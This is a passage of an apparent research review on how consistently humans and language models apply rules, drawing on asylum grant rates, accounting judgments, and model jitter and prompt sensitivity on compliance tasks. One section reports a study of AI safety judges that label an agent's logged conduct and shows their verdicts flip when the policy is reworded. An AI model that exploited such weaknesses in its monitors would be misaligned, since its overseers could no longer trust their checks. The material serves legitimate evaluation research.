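Some offices were fairly consistent, though. Two offices granted asylum at similar average rates, 35% and 38%, but only 6% of the officers in the first were far from their office's average, compared with 35% in the second. The researchers thought training, supervisors' reviews and quality checks could explain why some offices were more consistent. All eight offices had these on paper, so the difference may come from how well each office used them.

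The gap between individual judges has not closed since then. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a nonprofit that analyses court data, gives each judge's record over about six years. The rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These figures need more caution than the earlier ones because the national grant rate fell from 38% to 19% in the last of those years alone. A judge who heard most cases early in the period will therefore look more generous than an equally strict colleague who heard most of them late.

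### Strict judges and differently strict judges

Noise is the name that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, give to disagreement of this kind, such as when two judges in one courthouse pass different sentences for the same crime. They divide it into parts. Level noise is the difference between people's averages, as when one judge is generally harsher than another. Pattern noise is the difference that remains on particular cases. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the idea to cancer treatment, gives the example of one doctor who always marks out a larger area for radiation than another (level noise), and of doctors who respond differently to particular types of tumour (pattern noise). The parts add up when squared:

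system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

System noise here means the total disagreement about the same cases. Pattern noise includes occasion noise, which occurs when a person judges the same case differently at different times. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a judge who is sometimes tired, in a hurry or in a bad mood.

In an invented example of the calculation, two auditors, P and Q, score four gifts from 0 to 10 for how lavish they are.

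| Gift | P's score | Q's score | Average | Squared distance of each score from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hamper | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Second hamper | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| First dinner | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Second dinner | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

System noise squared is the average of the last column, which is 2. P's average score is 6 and Q's is 4, so each is one point from the overall average of 5, and level noise squared is 1. Pattern noise is what remains after removing the general difference in strictness, which means lowering all of P's scores by one point and raising all of Q's by one. P then has 7, 5, 5 and 3, and Q has 5, 3, 7 and 5. Each score is one point from the average for its gift, so pattern noise squared is also 1, and the two parts add up to 2. In the adjusted scores, P is harder than Q on hampers and easier on dinners.

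If the company treats any score above 5 as a violation, P reports both hampers and the first dinner, while Q reports only the first dinner. If P scores the first hamper again on Friday and gives it a 5, some of what looked like P's settled opinion of hampers was occasion noise. The company can detect occasion noise only by having the same person judge the same file twice.

Labels are harder to analyse than scores. A strict auditor and a lenient one will agree about a gift of a pen or a car, so if they differ only in strictness, only their labels for borderline gifts will differ. Coding the labels as 0 and 1 and doing the same calculation will make part of the difference in strictness appear as pattern noise.

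Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) point out in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* that some formulas for pattern noise can also mislead, because they use only the average label of each item. If everyone agrees that 60 of 100 items deserve a "yes" and the other 40 a "no", such a formula gives 0.49 even though there is no disagreement. The sum above avoids this by comparing people only on the same item.

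They studied plain yes/no questions, such as whether a simple statement like "He drinks milk" is plausible. People still disagreed enough to change ChatGPT's measured performance by more than 4%. This is some evidence that people will not be perfectly consistent on closed rules either, although carelessness may explain more of the disagreement than differences of opinion do. The sentencing and asylum studies did not isolate a closed rule, so they cannot be used to estimate how much people differ on one.

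The Second Circuit judges showed a lot of pattern noise. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges from most to least severe in each of 13 cases and averaged each judge's ranks. Of the 50 judges, 29 had an average within three places of the middle, but 26 of those 29 were among the ten most severe judges in at least one case and among the ten least severe in another. One judge gave the second-harshest sentence in one case and the mildest in another. Only two judges were consistently severe and one was consistently lenient.

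U.S. Sentencing Commission staff later reported that some judges in these data were relatively lenient with drug traffickers and harder on white-collar offenders, while others showed the opposite pattern. Partridge and Eldridge had tried and failed to find groups of judges with similar sentencing patterns. Because each judge sentenced each file only once, their results cannot separate a judge's lasting views from the mood of the day.

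Culture could affect either part. It might produce a threshold shift, a general move towards stricter or more lenient labels, so that auditors in one country scored every gift two points higher. Or the two countries might be equally strict on average, with one harder on hampers and the other on dinners. A company that compared only the share of violations in each country would detect the threshold shift but not the other difference. The asylum office with the Indian cases shows that this can happen.

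One can also split level noise, measured as variance, into a part between countries and a part within them. Suppose two auditors in one country have average scores of 7 and 5, and two in another have 5 and 3. The country averages are 6 and 4, each one point from the overall average of 5, so the variance between countries is 1. Each auditor is also one point from their own country's average, so the variance within countries is 1 as well. Country therefore accounts for half of the level noise. A study that reported only the country averages would leave out the variation within countries.

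### Accountants with the same standard

Accounting is a good place to look for an effect of culture because companies in many countries prepare their accounts under the same written rules, the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Many of these rules are open standards. One of them, IAS 37, covers contingencies, such as a lawsuit that a company may win or lose. An accountant has to decide whether to recognize the lawsuit, by entering it in the accounts as an asset or a liability, and whether to disclose it in the notes.

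Researchers in this field usually take their idea of culture from Geert Hofstede, a social psychologist who surveyed about 116,000 employees of one multinational company. He scored countries on dimensions such as how uncomfortable people are with uncertainty. Accounting researchers then reasoned that accountants from countries where people strongly dislike uncertainty would be more secretive and more conservative, meaning slow to record good news and quick to record bad news.

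Tsakumis (2007), in *The influence of culture on accountants’ application of financial reporting rules*, tested this by comparing Greek and American accountants. He predicted that the Greeks would be more likely to recognize a liability, less likely to recognize an asset, and less likely to disclose either. The Greeks were less likely to disclose, as he predicted, but he found no significant difference between the two groups in recognition.

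Two years later, in Journal of Accountancy's *IFRS* (2009), Tsakumis and two colleagues described the same experiment as showing that the two groups made different decisions, and gave these percentages:

| Decision about the lawsuit | Americans | Greeks |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize it as an asset | 33% | 65% |
| Recognize it as a liability | 72% | 59% |
| Disclose it in the notes | 84% | 56% |

The two accounts can be reconciled. The Americans were less likely to record the asset and more likely to record the liability, which is the opposite of what the cultural theory predicted. These percentages probably come from the supplementary analyses mentioned in the 2007 abstract, in which the Americans were consistently more conservative. The 2009 article gives no significance tests. The planned test of recognition therefore found nothing significant, and the supplementary analyses show only a possible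 difference in the unpredicted direction. The 2009 article's conclusion that national culture plays a significant role wherever accountants use judgment is too strong for the recognition half of the experiment.

If the two groups were the same size and each answer is coded as 0 or 1, the percentages imply that nationality accounts for roughly 10% of the variance in the asset answers, 2% in the liability answers and 9% in the disclosure answers. The rest is disagreement among accountants from the same country. About a third of the Americans and a third of the Greeks went against the majority of their compatriots on the asset. The gap between countries on the asset still isn't trivial. Taken at face value, it means that if 100 companies in each country had the same lawsuit, 32 more would record an asset in Greece than in the United States.

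Other researchers have found differences too, which the Journal of Accountancy article summarizes:

- Doupnik and Richter asked how likely a loss on a construction contract had to be before it was "probable", the point at which the company must record it. German accountants put the threshold at 66% on average and Americans at 74%. If a loss was 70% likely, the average German would record it and the average American would wait.
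- Schultz and Lopez found that French and German accountants recommended setting aside more money for warranty claims than Americans did.
- Doupnik and Riccio found Brazilian accountants much less likely than Americans to disclose contingencies in the notes.

The German, French and Brazilian results fit Hofstede's framework better than the Greek recognition result does. But if the framework can explain German conservatism by a dislike of uncertainty, it should also predict conservatism among Greeks. Adapting an auditor with a country's Hofstede scores would apparently have pushed the Greek version in the wrong direction on recognition.

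Salminen and colleagues (2018) report a similar balance between countries and individuals for online hate speech in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, But More by Individual*. Nationality might have been expected to matter more there than in accounting, because "hateful" is such an open standard. Country differences still matter because they affect the same people every time, whereas disagreements between individuals tend to cancel out over many decisions.

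### What does nationality stand for?

The Greek and American accountants in these studies differed in training as well as culture, because they studied under different national rules. "Probable" was already a defined term in American accounting, so American accountants were used to reading it in a particular way before they saw an international standard. German commercial law has long required prudence in company accounts, and a German who recorded a loss early may have been following that training. The gap between 66% and 74% could come entirely from the two sets of national rules, although those rules may themselves reflect older cultural differences.

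The effect of language is easier to isolate, because one person can read the same rule in two languages. Doupnik and Richter gave German accountants who were fluent in English about twenty expressions of probability from the accounting standards, in both languages. The accountants interpreted eight of them significantly differently in German than in English. On average, they took the English "remote" to mean a probability of 22.5% and its German translation, "äußerst gering", 9.2%.

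IAS 37 requires a company to disclose a possible liability unless the chance of having to pay is remote. If that chance were 15%, the average accountant in this group would not disclose the liability when working from the English text but would when working from the German one. The same accountants' readings of the two versions differ by 13 percentage points, compared with 8 points between Germans and Americans on "probable". The comparison is loose because the expressions differ, but it suggests that a poor translation can matter as much as nationality.

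The German translation of "remote" also varied between standards. In another standard, IAS 31, it was "unwahrscheinlich" (improbable), which could cover anything below 50%. Journal of Accountancy suggests that a fixed figure such as "10% or less" would remove the ambiguity, but that the profession probably would not accept one because it would turn a principle into a clear-cut rule.

Incentives also vary between countries, and they can change verdicts even when culture doesn't differ. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply global brands. Inspectors reported fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, when all its members were men, and when the supplier paid for the inspection. These are correlations, since the teams inspected different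 factories with different faults. Still, if suppliers pay for inspections more often in one country than in another, comparing the two will show a difference that looks like national leniency.

TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) follows 130 asylum judges who decided cases throughout the period from 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of applications at the end than at the start, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points, even though the judges' nationality and upbringing had not changed.

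During the last two of those years, 279 immigration judges resigned or lost their jobs, equal to about 38% of the number serving beforehand. Those who remained may have inferred what the administration wanted. They may also have had different cases to decide, and TRAC warns that dockets, detention and current policy all affect a judge's rate. Whatever the causes, the rates of judges who stayed in the same jobs changed by about as much as the largest gap between the Greek and American accountants.

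Chung (2017), in *Do differences in national cultures affect cross-country financial statement comparability under IFRS?*, tried to measure culture more directly. He compared company accounts across countries that use IFRS and found them less comparable where the countries differed more in trust, materialism and aversion to risk. He found only weak evidence that stricter enforcement of the accounting standards reduced this effect, and suggests this may be because enforcers share the culture of the people they check. Similarly, a local official who reviews an adapted AI auditor's labels may share its local assumptions and so fail to notice them. But Chung's evidence is correlational and concerns companies' published accounts, so differences in business and law could explain part of the effect.

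Nationality is therefore a poor measure of culture. Training might produce a gap that has nothing to do with values, or cancel out a gap that values would otherwise produce. Greek accountants, for example, could be culturally cautious, as the theory holds, but have learned habits at work that hide it. Researchers cannot change an accountant's culture while keeping her training, language and employer the same. They can come much closer with a language model by changing only the country named in its instructions.

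## How steady are a model's compliance labels before any cultural adaptation?

A model's compliance labels can change for reasons unrelated to culture, because a model can give different answers to the same text or change its answer when the text is reworded. So if the label on a gift record changes when an experimenter changes the country named in the instructions, the country may not be the cause. If 5% of an AI auditor's labels change each time a company reruns it on the same records, a 5% gap between its Estonian and Emirati versions is no evidence of a cultural effect. Several research groups have measured this instability, though mostly on tasks that only resemble compliance work.

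### How well do models check documents against rules?

In *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*, Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues (2025) gave six models passages from company reports and asked whether each passage satisfied a given accounting requirement. They took 100 requirements from IFRS, the international standards, and 120 from the Handelsgesetzbuch (HGB), Germany's commercial code. Auditors at the accounting firm PwC Germany supplied the correct answers. The models date from 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiment shows how much the instructions can matter.

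The researchers ran every model with eight prompts. GPT-4 did best overall, with an average F1 score of 72% on IFRS and 59% on the HGB. F1 falls both when a model misses correct labels and when it assigns wrong ones. GPT-4's score on the HGB ranged from 40% to 76% depending on the prompt, even though the requirements and passages stayed the same. The two prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning had the lowest scores on the HGB.

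The right answer was "no" for 82 of the 100 IFRS requirements. An auditor that always answered "no" would have been perfectly steady and scored at least as well as GPT-4 did on average. Steady labels are therefore of little use unless they are also accurate.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models on the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how they meet its rules. Hardly any real documentation is public, so the researchers had a model write 120 excerpts about fictional systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring. Each excerpt went to three of six people with legal training, from students to qualified lawyers. They scored the probability that it complied with a given article of the Act, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

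The experts agreed only moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. One credit-scoring excerpt received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement was what the previous section called level noise. It came from two experts, one who tended to score about 0.9 points low and another who tended to score about 0.6 points high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786.

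The researchers then compared each model with the median of the three expert scores, using weighted kappa, a similar measure that penalizes large gaps more than small ones. The results ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. These results don't show that Gemini agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other, because the median of three people's scores is steadier than any one person's, and alpha and kappa are different statistics.

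Some models were also more lenient than the experts. o3 mini scored 54% of the excerpts above the expert median and only 2% below it. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for "harsh" and "critical" answers, this small change in wording shifted its threshold and made it less lenient, but it did worse on the other three measures of agreement with the experts.

Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent accounting test in *IFRS Compliance Verification*. They paired paragraphs of IFRS with passages from company accounts and had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label 20,000 pairs as "complied", "not complied" or "not applicable". All three models gave the same label to 55.8% of the pairs, so the label for the other 44.2% depended on which model was used.

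Human analysts also found the disputed pairs hard. Three junior analysts each read the same 161 of these pairs. All three agreed on 81, split two to one on 75, and gave three different answers on 5. Their kappa was low, at 0.39, but the researchers had picked these pairs because the models disagreed about them, so the analysts would presumably agree more on ordinary pairs.

The models' errors were partly systematic. For example, GPT-4.1 used "not complied" too often. On the disputed pairs, a majority vote of the three models scored about 67%, while the best single model scored 71%. If their errors had been independent, the vote would probably have done better.

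### Running the same input twice

A flip is a change of label between two runs on the same document. Jitter is the share of labels that flip when someone runs exactly the same input again. Suppose that on each run a model labels a certain gift record "violation" with probability *p* and "compliant" otherwise. If the runs are independent, two of them disagree with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

which is 2% when *p* is 0.99, 18% when it is 0.9 and 50% when it is 0.5. An auditor's jitter is the average of this over all its documents. An auditor with a jitter of 2% could therefore be slightly unsure about everything, or certain about 96% of its files and tossing a coin over the remaining 4%.

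Developers usually try to remove jitter by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable next token. In theory, *p* then becomes 0 or 1 for every document, but in practice it often doesn't. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) lists possible reasons. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the result, and a provider may send identical requests to different machines. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. If that happens early in a model's written reasoning, everything after it can change.

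Researchers built 500 hard questions from decisions of United States federal appeals courts in which one judge dissented. Each question summarized the facts, gave the best argument for each side and asked who should win. The researchers asked three 2024 models each question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

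These figures count unstable questions, which makes the models look less steady than a count of disagreements between runs would. A question counts as unstable even if 19 of its 20 answers favour the same party, although only 19 of the 190 possible pairs of runs, or 10%, then disagree. The questions had also divided experienced judges. Still, only 24 of the 500 were unstable for all three models, about twice as many as coincidence would produce. The difficulty of the questions therefore explains only part of the instability, and much of the rest is specific to each model.

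*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured jitter on a different task, in which a model judges which of two chatbot answers is better. In a pilot with 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair of answers ten times at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the questions. On the rest, about a third of the pairs of runs disagreed, so the disagreement rate across all questions was 6.4%. In a full study with four judges, the rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least steady judge on one test. The low figure shows that substantial jitter isn't inevitable.

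The overall winner in the pilot was the same in all ten runs because flips in opposite directions largely cancelled out. A company that tracks only its auditor's violation rate could miss similar flips, since the rate might stay at 12% every month while the auditor flagged different employees. A public agency that rejected one of two identical files because of jitter would have a weak defense under the reasoning in Westar, because it could not point to a relevant distinction between the files.

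Labels are generally less consistent at higher temperatures. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two small OpenAI models 50 times each at temperature 1 on 29 pairs of good answers. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. Some of this variation came from the order of the answers, which changed between runs, because one of the models favoured whichever came first. The median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, so a few very inconsistent pairs account for much of the average.

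### Asking for the same thing in another way

Two offices of one company could word the instructions for the same rule differently without intending any difference in meaning. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts for a single task, which was to label questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a person, a number or a place. GPT-4o mini, run at temperature zero, was right 81% of the time with the best prompt, which began "Examine the meaning of the question", and 55% of the time with the worst, which began "If someone asks the following question". The model is small and dated, and one person wrote all the prompts and judged them equivalent, but a gap of 26 points is too large to dismiss as random variation.

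How a developer organizes the task can also matter. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) kept the definitions and basic instructions the same but varied whether the model labelled tweets for offensive language and hate speech together or separately, saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and also had to state its confidence. This made 12 designs, and seven models labelled 3,000 tweets three times under each, producing 755,999 usable labels for hate speech and as many for offensive language.

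The models were fairly consistent when the design stayed the same, with a median kappa of 0.91 between runs, but the median fell to 0.76 when the design changed. A company that tested its auditor only by rerunning it would have missed this drop. The researchers also could not predict the direction of the change. Batches of six raised the share of tweets labelled as hate speech in three models and lowered it in four. The choice of model mattered even more. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8% of the same tweets that way.

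People are sensitive to task design too. The researchers had 44,900 earlier human ratings of the same tweets, given under five versions of the task. They compared these with the models' labels from the six designs in which the models did not state their confidence, since the human raters never had to.

| Spread of the estimated share of tweets across task designs (standard deviation, in percentage points) | Human raters | Models | Ratio |
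|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Hate speech | 2.7 | 5.1 | 1.9 |

The models were less steady than people on this measure, though by less than a factor of ten, and the human and model versions of the task differed. Models may also respond differently from people to the same task design. Asking about both kinds of language together made people label fewer tweets as offensive and models label more.

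If an AI expense auditor checked claims one by one in one country and in batches in another, this difference in the software's setup could produce a gap between the countries' results that looks cultural.

### Rewriting a policy without changing it

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) is the closest study to a compliance audit. Models compared a log of an AI agent's actions with a written safety policy and labelled the agent's conduct "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers kept the log the same and rewrote the policy to test whether the labels stayed the same when the new policy meant the same thing, and whether they moved in the right direction when it didn't.

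Raw flips cannot answer the first question, because some labels would have flipped without any rewriting. The researchers therefore ran the original prompt three times at temperature zero to measure jitter and subtracted it:

excess flip rate = flip rate after the change − jitter

Suppose a company runs its gift auditor twice on the same 1,000 records and 50 labels differ, a jitter of 5%. It then rewrites the rule in equivalent words, and 80 labels differ from the original ones. The excess flip rate is 8% minus 5%, or 3%. The same measure works for any change to the input, such as a different country name. Because it is an average, it doesn't show which 30 of the 80 flips the rewriting caused. In a small sample, it can also be slightly below zero by chance.

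The equivalent rewrites were of three kinds. The first rearranged sentences, for example by changing active voice to passive. The second swapped words of the same legal force, such as "must not" and "is prohibited from". The third moved exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front. A model wrote the new versions, and three people checked them for changes in force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule or implied threshold. All three had to agree that nothing had changed.

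For the second question, the researchers compared a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. The strict version might count "any violation", while the lenient one might require a "clear and significant" violation. They tested four small, cheap models of the kind companies would use for high-volume checking, and one larger model, GPT-5.6-sol.

| Model | Jitter | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
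|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Without the correction for jitter, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked much worse than Claude Haiku. Its raw flip rate was 7% to 9% for each kind of rewrite, but nearly all of that was jitter. Haiku almost never changed its label on a rerun, so most of its flips came from the wording. Although an applicant might not care about the difference, a company would, because running the model several times would average away jitter but not the effect of the company's own phrasing.

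Moving the exceptions had the largest effect in three of the four small models, up to 9.1% for DeepSeek. Weng and her co-authors report 9.1% as the maximum for an equivalent rewrite, but their results also include 10.4% for Gemini when only the sentence structure changed. Gemini's figures are the least certain because it often returned answers that the software could not read.

All five models responded correctly to the lenient policy. Between 32% and 71% of labels flipped, virtually all from "unsafe" to "safe". The models seem to have mostly distinguished meaningful changes from meaningless ones, though they still reacted somewhat to the latter. Claude Haiku flipped labels about nine times as often for the lenient policy as for the equivalent rewrites, and for GPT-5.4-mini the gap was far larger. The table therefore doesn't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the small models reacted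 to both kinds of change with comparable strength and could not tell them apart.

The researchers counted a case as clear if human raters had given it the same label under strict and lenient criteria. In the four small models, flips on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite made up between 18% and 43% of all observed flips. In one case, every run under the original policy labelled an agent "unsafe" for refusing a plainly illegal request. When the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy, the label changed to "safe", which looks like the right one.

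The range of 18% to 43% includes jitter, so the result for GPT-5.6-sol is hard to interpret. This model had no excess flips after equivalent rewrites, yet 31% of its flips were on clear cases. Weng and colleagues treat this as a remaining failure and rate the model "fragile". But if rewording adds no flips beyond jitter, the flips on clear cases may also be jitter. That is still a defect in an auditor, but rewriting the policy would not fix it. The evidence that rewording causes flips on clear cases is stronger for the small models, whose excess flip rates on those cases alone were between 2.7% and 6.5%.

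Another test resembled giving an auditor instructions that mention an irrelevant fact. The researchers added a version number, notes about a review committee and similar details to the policy. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of labels flipped, mostly towards "unsafe". GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate, but its jitter was 6.8%, so the added details may have caused only a few percentage points of its flips. The shift towards "unsafe" is stronger evidence that the details had an effect, since jitter alone would not be expected to make labels stricter. Perhaps the official-looking text made the policy seem more severe.

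The results partly depended on the policy. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess flip rate of the four small models to the largest. A ministry would therefore have to test its chosen model on its own rules rather than rely on a published score. Both policies were in English and far shorter than a food-import code.

Even GPT-5.6-sol, which had no excess flips after equivalent rewrites, changed 59% of its labels under the lenient policy, as it should have, because that policy changed the threshold. If a cultural instruction such as "respect local customs of generosity" leads a model to relax a rule, its labels could shift much more than they did after any of the equivalent rewrites.

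### Are closed rules steadier than open standards?

One would expect a model's labels to be steadier when the rule is precise. If a rule sets a limit of 50 dollars, the probability *p* of "violation" should be close to 0 or 1 for nearly every record, so 2*p*(1 − *p*), the chance that two independent runs disagree, will be small. A ban on "lavish" gifts leaves many records with intermediate values of *p*, where disagreement is more likely.

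The appeals-court questions fit this expectation. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert compare answers in which the same model had favoured opposite parties. The expert found no unsound reasoning, only arguments weighed differently. In one case, all three models found in some runs that a restriction on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary" to serve the state's interest, and in other runs that it was not. An open standard might be expected to produce such flips, but there are no similar questions under closed rules for comparison.

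Liu compares two kinds of task and concludes that models are steadier when facts anchor the answer. The models sorted questions by type and rated political statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness. Results from different prompts seemed to agree much better on the rating task, but mainly because the measure gave credit for near misses. If the six steps are evenly spaced, neighbouring ratings count as 80% agreement. When Liu required identical ratings, any two prompts matched on only 46% to 71% of the statements. GPT-4o mini's prompts averaged 71% agreement on question sorting, which also had six labels and was supposedly the less stable task. A compliance label allows no credit for near misses, so the finding gives little support to closed rules.

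In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran tested a related kind of steadiness, whether a model follows the law when other considerations favour a different outcome. They gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had used with judges and law students. The case came in four versions, with stronger or weaker precedent and a more or less sympathetic defendant. The human judges had favoured the sympathetic defendant more than the students did and followed precedent less. GPT-4o and the other leading models that Posner and Saran tried behaved more like the students.

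The researchers also told GPT-4o which judicial philosophy to use. It gave legalistic reasons for upholding the decision when told to be a formalist, who decides by legal rules alone. When told to be a legal realist, who also considers the social and political effects of a ruling, it discussed the realities of modern warfare and upheld the decision again. The result was the same under every philosophy they tried, but a manager who read only the reasons might have thought the instruction had changed it. An instruction to respect local values could similarly change an auditor's explanations without changing its labels, though a single case, in which the law may have clearly favored one result, cannot show how often that would happen.

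Critics objected that a war crimes appeal is unusual work for a judge. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran responded by using GPT-5 to repeat a different experiment, which Klerman and Spamann had run with professional judges. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party. These results suggest that capable models resist at least one kind of irrelevant influence. However, sympathy for a person is different from deference to a culture, especially when a developer's instructions ask for that deference.

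Human inspectors are not always more consistent when they apply closed rules. In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), John and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing-home regulation in the United States and Australia. American inspectors applied more than 500 fairly specific federal rules, while Australian inspectors applied 31 broad standards, including one that asked for a homelike environment. The Australian ratings were more consistent. The Braithwaites argued that nobody could check hundreds of rules properly, so each American inspector concentrated on some and neglected others. Inspectors therefore had a great deal of discretion over which rules to enforce, even though each rule left little room for judgment.

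A long rulebook can make it harder for a language model to identify which rules apply. In the accounting study by Akasukpe and colleagues, humans had labeled nearly three-quarters of the disputed pairs "not applicable". In many of these cases, at least one model had applied a requirement that did not govern the passage. The system also had to search 3,489 paragraphs for the relevant requirements, and when these had not appeared in its training, its first fifteen results included fewer than half of them. Making each rule more precise would not solve either problem. A flat limit of 50 dollars should produce steady labels once the auditor has found the rule and recognized that it applies, but a company that replaced "lavish" with two hundred separate limits might end up with a less consistent auditor.

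## Do cultural cues change verdicts that should not depend on culture?

The ideal experiment on cultural adaptation would have the same model apply one written rule to the same documents as an Emirati, an Estonian and a Kazakh auditor, then compare the labels. Version A of the gift rule sets a limit of 50 dollars, so any difference in labels beyond the model's normal run-to-run variation would be an error. Version C exempts customary local hospitality, so some labels should differ, and the experimenter would check whether they differed where the customs do.

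No published study appears to have tested directly whether cultural cues change an AI auditor's verdicts when they should not. The evidence comes from related experiments in which the task is not checking a document against a rule, or the cultural cue describes someone other than the auditor.

### The nearest experiments

Several research groups have changed the language in which a model judges. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) studies the language and clause structure of the criteria that models apply to Korean support dialogues. It cites Mahmood and colleagues, who adapted a judge's instructions to five languages and found that the judge rankings changed with the language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models' verdicts in English matched their verdicts in other European languages better than their verdicts in Arabic or Telugu. Zhou and colleagues,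 cited in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), found that ratings were more lenient in languages with less training data.

These results should worry an authority that accepts applications in both Arabic and English. But a model may understand Telugu less well than English, which would make its verdicts differ regardless of the values it had learned.

Another design comes closer in form because it keeps the document fixed and changes only the model. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes earlier research that trained a separate "virtual judge" on the past cases of each region, such as Beijing or Shanghai, and compared the sentences these judges gave for the same case. To validate the method, the researchers built sets of cases with identical facts and deliberately different sentences. However, each virtual judge learns from its region's verdicts, so it will reproduce a regional difference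 whatever caused it. A culturally adapted auditor instead learns about a place's values, and it is an open question whether those values change its verdicts.

A cultural cue can describe the judge ("You are a compliance officer in Almaty"), the user who asks for the verdict, or the case, as when an expense record mentions that the employee is Muslim. Only a cue about the judge adapts the auditor to a culture. Changing a verdict because of the employee's religion is also a fault, and possibly illegal, but a model can have this fault without being adapted.

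### House numbers and biryani

*Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) compared cultural cues with placebo cues, much as drug trials use an inert pill to account for patients who improve for reasons unrelated to the drug. The study added a detail about an imagined person to multiple-choice questions. The cultural cues were a country, a first name, a food and a word for a relative. The placebo cues were an illness, a hobby, a programming language, a planet and a house number. Illnesses and hobbies are not entirely free of culture, but they are much less tied to a region than a country's name is.

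Each kind had 30 versions, such as sushi and bratwurst, or house numbers 8 and 14. The researchers worded every prompt in five ways and took 50 questions from each of four datasets, for a total of 270,000 answers per model. The answers in two of the datasets, one of them on regional etiquette, were supposed to depend on culture. The answers in the other two, one on science and one on everyday moral judgments, were supposed to be the same everywhere.

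On the science questions, Llama 3 changed up to 15 of its 50 answers when the prompt contained a country or a food. The changes made no cultural sense. Naming India changed 7 answers, while naming biryani, the food that stood for India, changed 14. A model answering as an Indian would presumably have reacted similarly to both cues.

Mukherjee and his co-authors compared the kinds of cue by measuring how much a model's answers to a question varied across the 30 versions. If house number 8 led to answer B under all five wordings and house number 14 under only two, the house number was affecting the answer. Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 varied about as much with placebo cues as with cultural ones. Illness cues changed Llama 3's science answers more than any other kind did. Only GPT-4 behaved roughly as hoped, although it was somewhat inconsistent on the moral questions, perhaps because some of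 them were ambiguous.

The placebo cues, which have no cultural meaning, disrupted Llama 3's verdicts about as much as the cultural cues did, so we cannot safely conclude that culture was changing its grasp of chemistry. Comparing the two kinds of cue also controls for jitter, which affects both equally.

These results do not prove that culture had no effect of its own. The measure counts variation but ignores its direction, so scattered flips from house numbers could look the same as cultural flips that all went one way. One-way flips would be worse in an auditor because they would produce a threshold shift. The cue is also ambiguous, since the model could have taken the imagined person to be itself, the user or a character in the question. The four models are now old, and GPT-4 was the most capable of them, which gives some reason to expect that newer models handle irrelevant details better.

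### The same symptoms in a different patient

In *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri (2026) tested newer models by putting the cultural cue in the case itself. They took 150 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and described the patient as Indigenous Canadian, Middle Eastern Muslim or Southeast Asian. Some versions changed only the patient's identity. Others changed only the context, for example by having the symptoms begin during evening prayer at a mosque, and the rest changed both. A clinician confirmed that the correct answer stayed the same. They also made a neutral version of each question by adding a sentence about the patient arriving with a relative and showing ID. Including the originals, there were 1,650 questions.

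The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models replied without an explanation. The cultural columns are averages over the three groups.

| Model | Original | Neutral sentence | Identity | Context | Identity and context |
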